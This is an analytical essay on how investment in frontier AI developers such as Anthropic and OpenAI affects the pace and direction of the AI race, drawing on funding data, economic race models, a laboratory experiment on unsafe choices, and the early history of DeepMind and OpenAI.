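# How investment in leading AI developers affects the AI race

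## What an investor gives a developer, and how to tell whether it mattered

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains some of the most capable AI systems of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known of those not owned by an older technology company. Google, Meta and others run their own laboratories. These developers are in a race in that each gains from being first and responds to what the others achieve, and much the same is true of the governments behind them. The race is expensive, and for most of their history OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned, with outside investors covering the difference.

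Investing in a leading AI developer may change the pace of AI, which is how soon a given capability arrives. It may also change the direction of AI, which is who builds the capability, for what use and with how much care. Or it may change neither, because someone else would have invested instead.

### What the money buys

An investor's money goes mostly to computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on the industry, estimated Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for computing used in research and training, $2.7 billion for computing that served customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch worked from press reports, but its computing total of $6.8 billion was close to the $7.3 billion that Anthropic later disclosed for that year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. MiniMax and Z.ai,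 two much smaller Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares. Research computing took about 45% of expenses at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, and staff took 15% and 23%. None of these breakdowns lists training data separately, so its cost is included in the other categories.

OpenAI is larger. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (ProPakistani, *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025*, 2026). It spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 (Ed Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Where's Your Ed At).

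These sums become outdated quickly. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its $81.3 billion share sale in November 2026, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, would pay for about two years of computing at that rate, and for much less if spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

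### Forms of funding

Not every investment reaches the developer.

| Form | What the developer receives | What it gives up | New resources for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Cash | No ownership, though a donor may ask for a board seat | Yes |
| New shares (primary purchase) | Cash | Part of the company | Yes |
| Existing shares (secondary purchase) | Nothing; the previous owner gets the money | Nothing new | Not directly |
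| Cloud credits | Computing from one supplier | Usually shares, and some freedom to change supplier | Yes, but only as computing |
| Loans and convertible notes | Cash | Repayment, or shares later | Yes, until repayment |
| Purchase commitments by the developer | Reserved computing capacity | Years of payments, often owed whether or not it uses the capacity | No cash, but access to chips |

A stock-market listing can include both primary and secondary purchases. On the cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told buyers that it would receive nothing from the shares that existing holders were selling. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each. About 956 million of them were new, and Anthropic stood to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The remaining $2 billion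 or so went to earlier owners. Ordinary trading on the exchange since then has been secondary, so none of that money goes to Anthropic. Such trading can still help a developer indirectly if it raises the share price, because the developer can then raise more money next time for the same stake in the company.

Cloud credits are harder to value. Cloud providers rent out computing power at scale, and the three that matter most here are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They reported in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the agreements required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which they called circular spending. The developer still gets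 the use of the chips, but the headline figure is a poor guide to what the investment is worth, because the provider earns back part of what it put in and the developer cannot spend that part on salaries or a competing supplier.

Lenders have also become important, sometimes without lending to the developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* described a deal named Big Sky, in which a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt. Anthropic also promised Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon $110 billion through 2036, regardless of how much capacity it uses. Unlike funding, these commitments send money from the developer to the supplier. But a signed contract makes it easier for the supplier to borrow and build, so a commitment can increase the supply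 of computing power before the developer has paid for it.

### What passes besides money

Investors also give and receive things that no funding total includes. Each of these non-financial channels could alter a race:

- Votes and board seats let an investor press a developer to release a system sooner, hold it back or replace its leaders.
- Information about models and methods helps an investor that builds its own AI to catch up with the company it funds.
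- Exclusivity ties a developer to one supplier or seller, and can leave competitors short of computing or customers.
- Endorsement by a respected backer changes how staff, investors, rivals or officials regard a developer, so that people and money follow which would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
- Contacts with customers, suppliers and officials can bring a developer contracts or permissions that it would have waited longer for.
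- Staff who move between investor and developer carry know-how with them, and a researcher whom one laboratory gains is often one that another loses.
- Norms, such as an expectation of safety testing or of rapid release, can pass from an investor to a developer and then to its competitors.

The best evidence for any of these is about information. One cloud provider told the FTC that its partnership amounted to a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". One reason for partnering, according to a provider's internal document that the FTC quoted in a summary of the study, was that the company would learn the "art" of refining AI models faster than if it waited for its own to mature. So investing in a developer may also make the investor a stronger competitor. The FTC's staff anonymized the findings, however, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a given term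 belongs to. The information they received from the companies also ends in September 2024.

At Anthropic, at least, investors have less voting power than the sums they invested would suggest. The company's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' account of the prospectus. Their leverage probably comes from supplying Anthropic's computing and from cloud marketplaces, which brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

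### The counterfactual test

To say that an investment mattered is to compare the world with it to the world without it. The second of these is the counterfactual, and nobody gets to observe it. For the financial part of an investment, the comparison comes down to a product:

*E* = *A* × (1 − *d*) × *p* × (1 + *r*)

Here *A* is the amount of new resources that reaches the developer. Displacement, *d*, is the share of the investment that other investors would have supplied anyway. *p* is the progress that an extra dollar buys. The rival response, *r*, is the progress competitors gain or lose for each unit the funded developer gains. It is positive if they speed up to match, and negative if they give up or lose staff and chips. *E* is the total change in progress across the field.

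In an invented example, an investor buys $10 billion of new shares, and others would have bought $8 billion of them without that investor. Displacement is 80%, and the real addition is $2 billion. If each extra billion brings the developer's next system forward by a week, the developer gains two weeks. If rivals respond with half as much extra progress between them, the field gains three weeks of work in total. If displacement were 98% and everything else stayed the same, the field's gain would shrink to about two days. The investment is $10 billion in both cases, so you can't tell much about a funding round's effect from its size.

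*E* is not quite the same as pace. The date a capability first appears depends mainly on the leading developer, so funding the fourth-place developer may add to the total without changing that date, unless the leader notices and speeds up.

Each factor is hard to observe. Even the amount is less certain than it looks, because press releases add together cash, credits and promises. Part of what Amazon and Google have offered Anthropic depends on conditions or performance targets. Developers can also leave money unspent. According to Mint, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June 2026, equal to 80% of everything it had ever raised. Unspent money is still useful, because a large reserve lets a developer order more computing and survive if it misjudges growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging growth by a single year could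 bankrupt a company that orders computing far ahead.

Displacement is the hardest effect to trace, because no record shows the offers other investors would have made. At best, an outsider can look for signs that others were waiting to buy. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78 and that they opened 34% higher still. If one small buyer had stayed out, another would have bought the shares. Demand can be much weaker in early rounds. According to the title of Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of an interview with the investor Anj Midha, 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. That claim is second-hand, and firms that refused at one price might have accepted at a lower one. If it is even roughly right, a dollar invested in that round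 displaced far less money from other investors than a dollar invested in 2026.

An investor displaced from one developer may fund its competitor instead. In October 2026 OpenAI was hurrying to raise about $30 billion before Anthropic's listing, and some investors told Reuters they saw this as an attempt to lock in funds that might otherwise go to Anthropic (The Straits Times, *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*). An investment can therefore displace a lot of other funding for one company while displacing little for the field as a whole.

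The effect of an investment depends on what the developer is short of. Developers often have to order computing capacity before they know their demand, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers of Anthropic running into usage limits and outages because the company had too little capacity. When chips are scarce, extra money mostly raises their price or gets the buyer served sooner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But The Information reported from a panel with executives of three cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, that capital was the main bottleneck. These executives run businesses that need capital, and they were talking about building data centres, not renting space in them. Both claims could therefore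 be true, with capital limiting the companies that build data centres but not the developers that rent from them.

Research spending also has no fixed rate of return. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research. A competitor who learns which experiments worked can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost, so an investor's money can end up funding part of a competitor's progress.

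Rivals respond to products, hiring and rumours as well as to funding, and separating the effects of these is guesswork. Anecdotes suggest that a developer's funding can discourage rivals or spur them to raise more. At an FTC event, a reporter described a start-up that had raised money for an idea and then found that OpenAI, with $13 billion behind it, was pursuing the same one. The start-up complained, "How are we supposed to compete against that?" That company might well give up. OpenAI, faced with Anthropic's listing, hurried to raise more money. Formal race models are attempts to predict when to expect each response.

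### Direction without pace

If chip factories and cloud providers have already settled how many AI chips will exist next year, extra money for one developer can change who gets the chips but not how many there are. The capability then arrives at about the same time, but from a different company. Something like this may already be happening at cloud providers. In a document the FTC obtained, an employee of one provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips and that the discounts were "driving hoarding behavior".

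An investor can also change a developer's direction through non-financial channels, with no chips involved. A board member might persuade a developer to test a system for longer, or to refuse a military contract, whether or not the developer needed the investor's money. The product above therefore measures only part of an investor's effect, and for a small investor with a board seat it may be the smaller part.

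### Two starting positions

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to fund frontier developers. Some safety-minded investors, whose stated aims include reducing the risks of advanced AI, argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, that some developers are more careful than others, and that the leaders influence what competitors and regulators see as normal. They conclude that funding a careful developer is worthwhile if it moves that developer into the lead, even if it also speeds up AI development a little. Amodei made a version of this argument after the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". However, he has an interest in the argument because his company receives the money, and the promise has not yet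 been tested by a falling share price.

Opponents reply that the money buys chips and researchers whatever the developer's intentions. Competitors then match it, and one more well-funded company at the front leaves every other company with a smaller lead and less time for testing. Opponents can find support in Anthropic's prospectus, from which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI comes to speed up its own research. Defenders can answer the first point by saying that a careful company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a careless one. The second is harder to answer, because a company with that plan has to move fast to survive.

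Both camps put a high value on time. Amodei himself wrote in September 2026 that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The camps disagree about how much time an investment takes away, which depends on *d*, *p* and *r*, and about how much time a more careful leader is worth.

If an investor's money was fully displaced, meaning that others would have given the developer the same amount anyway, it did neither harm nor good. An investor who defends a purchase on those grounds cannot also claim credit for putting a careful developer ahead. Both claims can hold only if the money would otherwise have gone to a different frontier developer, or if the investor contributed something besides money.

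## What race models and experiments predict when one competitor gets more money

Economists have modelled races to invent things since the 1970s, mostly as patent races, in which the first company to make the invention gets the right to sell it and the others get nothing. Researchers worried about AI later added the possibility that a hurried winner causes a disaster. The models make different predictions about what happens when one competitor gets more money. Most of the differences come from a few assumptions, some of which fit AI developers badly.

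### The patent race

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models several firms competing for a prize that goes entirely to the first to succeed. The firms work independently, and each chooses how much to spend. A firm's spending sets a rate, which measures how likely it is to succeed in a given year. At a rate of 0.2, a firm that has not yet succeeded has about an 18% chance of doing so in the next year. More spending raises the rate, though past some point each extra dollar raises it by less.

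If *h* is a firm's own rate and *a* is the sum of its rivals' rates, then:

expected wait until someone succeeds = 1 / (*a* + *h*)

the firm's chance of winning = *h* / (*a* + *h*)

In an invented example, developers A and B each have a rate of 0.2. An investor then gives A enough money to raise its rate to 0.3.

| What happens | Rate of A | Rate of B | Expected wait | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
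| No investment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 years | 50% |
| B carries on as before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 years | 60% |
| B matches the increase | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.67 years | 50% |
| B falls back | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 years | 75% |

If B matches, the investment brings the invention forward by ten months but leaves A no more likely to win. If B falls back, the invention arrives no sooner, but A is much more likely to make it first. The same investment can therefore change only the pace or only the direction, depending on what B does. In the counterfactual product, the rival response *r* is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

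Suppose the investor leaves A alone and funds a new entrant with a rate of 0.1. The wait is again 2.0 years. A and B each have a 40% chance of winning, and the entrant has 20%. Loury found that existing firms cut their spending when another joins, but not by enough to cancel the entrant's contribution, so the invention still comes earlier with more firms.

These effects are smaller if the new investment displaces money from other investors. If A's original rate of 0.2 already depended on those investors, and the new investor crowds out enough of their money to cancel 90% of the gain, A's rate rises only to 0.21 and the wait falls by about 22 days.

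The arithmetic depends on some odd assumptions. In Loury's model, progress never accumulates, so a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started. Firms also don't learn from each other. AI developers do, and when B learns from A, A's money raises B's rate of success even if B spends nothing extra. The model also has only one prize, whereas the second-best AI developer can still have a very good business.

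The assumption in Loury's model that matters most for investors is that firms are never short of money. Each firm spends on research until another dollar is no longer worth it, so it would save an extra billion dollars rather than spend it on research. An investment changes the race only if the developer could not have raised the money elsewhere, or could have raised it only on worse terms.

### Does the rival spend more or less?

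The table does not show how B would respond. Loury's model predicts that firms of equal size each spend less as competition grows. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption and predicts that each firm spends more.

They disagreed with Loury about when a firm pays. Loury's firm pays for its research in one lump at the start. Lee and Wilde's firm pays continuously and stops when somebody wins. With *V* for the value of the prize, *x* for spending and *i* for the interest rate, the firm's expected profit is:

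Loury: *Vh* / (*a* + *h* + *i*) − *x*

Lee and Wilde: (*Vh* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *i*), less any fixed cost of starting

When rivals get stronger, *a* goes up. In Loury's formula, this lowers the expected prize but not the cost, so research becomes less worthwhile for most firms. In Lee and Wilde's formula, it lowers both, because a shorter race costs less. A firm can also expect less from holding back, since a strong rival will probably win before next year, so it spends more now.

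AI developers have both lump-sum and running costs. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments to Google and Amazon resemble the lump sum in Loury's model, while salaries and short-term chip rentals are closer to the running cost in Lee and Wilde's. A developer that has already contracted for most of its computing would probably respond less to a rival's funding than one that can still adjust its budget each quarter.

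In Loury's model, where firms pay their research costs upfront, a firm responds to stronger rivals by spending more if its own discovery rate exceeds the sum of its rivals' rates and the interest rate, and by spending less if its rate is below that sum. Suppose the leader's rate is 0.3, the follower's is 0.2 and the interest rate is 5%. Extra money for the follower makes the leader spend more, because 0.3 is above 0.25 (0.2 + 0.05). Extra money for the leader makes the follower spend less, because 0.2 is below 0.35 (0.3 + 0.05). In Lee and Wilde's model, extra money for either firm makes the other spend more.

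Both models also imply that firms spend more than is good for them as a group. When A's chance of winning rose from 50% to 60%, B's fell by the same ten points. A and its investor count that as a gain, although much of the money only improved one company's chances at the other's expense.

### Laggards who give up

The economist Jennifer Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) calls models of this kind static, because each firm picks one level of investment and keeps it. No firm can fall behind or give up in such a model. Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) lets firms watch each other's progress and respond to it.

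Suppose a leader needs two more steps to finish and a follower needs five. If the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too and still finish first, and the prize is large enough to make that worthwhile. The follower can foresee that spending money would only make the leader speed up, so it drops out.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that a follower may quit even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way to jump ahead.

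An investment in one developer can slow the field down if it leads a rival to give up. If A's rate rises to 0.3 and B leaves altogether, the expected wait is 3.33 years, ten months longer than without the investment. A is then certain to win and, with no competitor left, may work more slowly.

I don't expect many well-funded AI developers to behave like the follower in these models, because a new method can put a follower ahead of the leader and a developer in second place can still make money. Google, for example, sped up after ChatGPT appeared. A start-up with one product and eighteen months of cash is much more like the models' follower.

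### A race in which cutting corners helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model that includes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

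A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the reduction gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.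 Otherwise, more teams or more enmity reduces safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the capability gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while losing to the leader is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These values are equal at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking a leader whose safety is at or below that level. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore proportional to its lead.

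The table puts numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The pattern in these results is more useful than the percentages, which are no guide to the real risk because nobody knows what *μ* is for AI. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every pair of rows, and so does going from mild to complete enmity. Knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is in a close race has a reason to cut corners. One exception is that extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case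 only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

### What an investor can move

An investor can change the number of teams by funding a new one or paying for a merger, and can change the gap between the top two by funding one of them. If the leader has a capability of 1.5, the second team has 1.2, and enmity is complete, the gap of 0.3 gives a 70% risk of disaster. Money that lifts the leader by 0.2 lowers the risk to 50%, while the same money given to the second team raises it to 90%. The risk reaches 100% if the second team draws level, and falls to 50% only when that team is 0.5 ahead.

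This is a problem for a safety-minded investor who backs a careful developer in second place. The race gets closer as the developer catches up, and the investor may run out of money before the developer is clearly ahead. But the model also leaves out the investor's main reason for backing this developer, which is that it is more careful than its rivals. Every team in the model has the same attitude to risk, and the leader is careful only because its lead allows it to be.

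In the model, a leader can take more care when its rivals trust it enough to accept its success. All teams share one value of enmity, *e*, but the leader's safety depends on how much the *second* team would mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share very large profits, which an investor could request as a condition of funding. With two teams, public capabilities and *μ* = 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

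Information is harder for investors to use well, because telling one developer about another's progress might lead both to cut corners on safety. But secrecy can also damage trust, as Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledged, and rivals who don't trust each other will struggle to reach agreements.

In this model, a lead increases safety partly because the leader has no other use for it. Winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning by a small one, so the leader uses its whole margin for precautions. A real company can use its margin to gain more customers or extend its lead. Precautions may also help it compete, if customers will pay more for a reliable system. Real developers also choose again every few months, and their race has no single end point.

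*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models two states that must either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. When the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. When one is clearly ahead and a catastrophe would be more harmful, the frontrunner may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A larger lead can therefore make the leader more careful without making the race safe. The laggard in this case does the opposite of what Harris and Vickers would predict.

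### Testing people in a laboratory race

These predictions assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han observed how people behaved. They adapted the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe work is slower and more expensive, and whoever skips it bears the risk.

The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, each of whom had played against one other participant. Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both played Safe, and 2 if both played Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended,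 the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was highest for a winner who had always played Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and half as high for one who had played Unsafe half the time.

These payoffs favor playing Unsafe, but the risk can outweigh the gain. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Someone who always plays Unsafe against a Safe opponent can expect about 109 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 49 when it is 60%, and 12 when it is 90%.

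Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. The preregistered comparison, between the 60% and 90% groups, showed practically no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03). The 10% group differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount (0.34 and 0.32). However, the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% of the 60% group, so some of the difference may come from who took part. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

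The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory, meaning they chose them after seeing their original predictions fail.

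There is another problem with applying the result to funding. A gap opens only when one player chooses Unsafe more often than the other, so the player who is behind has been the more cautious of the two. Cautious people probably stay cautious, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. An investment is more like a head start from outside. Testing that would require giving some players extra steps at random, which the researchers did not do.

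The experiment's stakes were a few pounds, and an Unsafe player endangered nobody else. An AI developer answers to a board, customers and regulators, and its accidents may hurt people who had no part in the race. The experiment gives some reason to expect a developer to cut corners when a rival does, but little evidence on whether the rival's funding would have the same effect.

### When rivals slow down together

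In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled when two profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without a government making them. They published the paper in September, shortly after Amodei called for developers to pace frontier development.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than a full race. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge has reached. While that firm is above this level, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

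The simplest case has a constant risk, *λ*, whenever capability is ahead of safety:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Two firms that race together gain extra profit growth of 0.5, so racing is worthwhile for both if the risk is below 0.5. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that never slows down, gives up growth of 1, so it does this only if the risk is above 1. Between the two cutoffs, each firm wants to do what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh worked through one such case with a rising risk, in which a leader that slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if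 its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader therefore races, although both firms would be better off if both held back.

Development costs nothing in this model, so cash has no direct effect, but investors can still influence the race indirectly. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a huge funding round may convince a rival that the funded firm will stop holding back, even before anyone spends the money. Money for safety research could also raise *g*. If *λ* is 0.9 and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.8, and the all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. When risk grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, patience also helps firms maintain restraint, so investors who want quick profits may make restraint harder to maintain.

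Secrecy can also make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that develop systems internally and reveal them only after a delay, which lets a firm race unseen and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. They propose placing an outside evaluator inside each company, which an investor could demand as a condition of funding. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors might suggest the opposite, since its teams are safest when they know nothing. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn to cut corners but not to respond to a rival who breaks a truce.

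Real developers would find such a truce harder than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. There are more than two of them, and a newly funded entrant need not honour an understanding that the others reached. They also have no agreed measure of how far safety knowledge has advanced. If one company puts the risk at 0.3 and another at 1.2, the first will race whatever the second does.

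## DeepMind's early investors and the founding of OpenAI

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose backers included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. In 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI as an alternative to Google, and in 2023, after falling out with OpenAI, he founded another developer, xAI. One interpretation is that funding one laboratory led to the next, so a few million dollars invested in DeepMind in 2010 eventually added two competitors to the race. This assumes that OpenAI and xAI would not exist without the earlier investments, which is a stronger claim than that their founders were reacting to those investments.

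### Who paid for DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him stalling before he could bring himself to say the term. Hassabis was starting DeepMind and had no product in mind, which made it hard to find investors. One investor, David Gammon, agreed only after the founders pitched to his wife and three sons.

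That December, Thiel's firm Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, valuing the company at about $5 million. Sebastian Mallaby wrote in his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, that "there was no other capital available", according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*. That isn't literally true, since the Gammons also invested. But a founder who sells nearly half his company for $2.3 million probably has no better offer, so this money displaced very little other investment, and few later investments in AI are likely to have had as much effect per dollar.

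Musk, a friend of Thiel's, also bought a stake. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might be dangerous, and not to make a return. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given money to research on AI risk, wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund stayed out of the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He did not say in the comment why he invested. A 1% stake might get an investor a conversation with the founders, but it would carry little voting power.

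### The sale to Google

Thiel had lost interest by late 2012 because he found AI too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. Founders Fund then withdrew a promised $10 million from a round in which Hassabis hoped to raise $65 million. Hassabis found replacement funding at the last moment and nearly missed payroll. He was tired of fundraising, and Google had recently written to him.

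Musk may have prompted Google's interest in DeepMind by boasting of his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. If so, he unintentionally gave a competitor valuable information. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, and Facebook offered more than Google did. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could supply enough computing power.

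Google paid $650 million for DeepMind. Hassabis seems to have chosen the buyer himself, and their stakes did not give Musk or Tallinn the power to stop him. Thiel did more than any other investor to bring about the sale, by refusing to invest more. The sale also quickened DeepMind's pace, and the company was soon spending $260 million a year on staff, four times what Hassabis had struggled to raise in his last round.

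DeepMind's founders wanted some protection from Google, their new owner. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, and Google agreed to one but kept its membership secret. DeepMind invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to a meeting of the board at SpaceX, and both later backed OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him. The board may have helped a competitor, and it did little visible to restrain Google. Hassabis spent several more years trying to separate DeepMind from Google, or at least to make it more independent, but failed.

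### An alternative to Google

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, with safety as "a first-class requirement". By November the plan required board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

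Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because of an argument with Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Altman's email is better evidence of why OpenAI began, because he wrote it nine years before the lawsuit. But Musk was already afraid of DeepMind in February 2016, when he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

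He may also have acted out of resentment. Mallaby portrays him as still bitter, a year later, that DeepMind had rejected his bid. The emails do not show whether fear of the company, resentment, or both led him to fund a competitor.

### A billion dollars pledged

OpenAI's founders considered announcing $100 million in funding. Musk told them this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

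The announcement was partly a recruiting tool, and DeepMind reacted before it was public. On December 11, 2015, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone joining OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. By February, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, was reporting that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, and Musk's answer was to pay more.

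This is a rival response, but much of the spending produced no extra research. When two laboratories bid for the same scientist, they raise the scientist's pay without increasing the amount of work one person can do. Higher pay may attract more people to the field, though that takes years.

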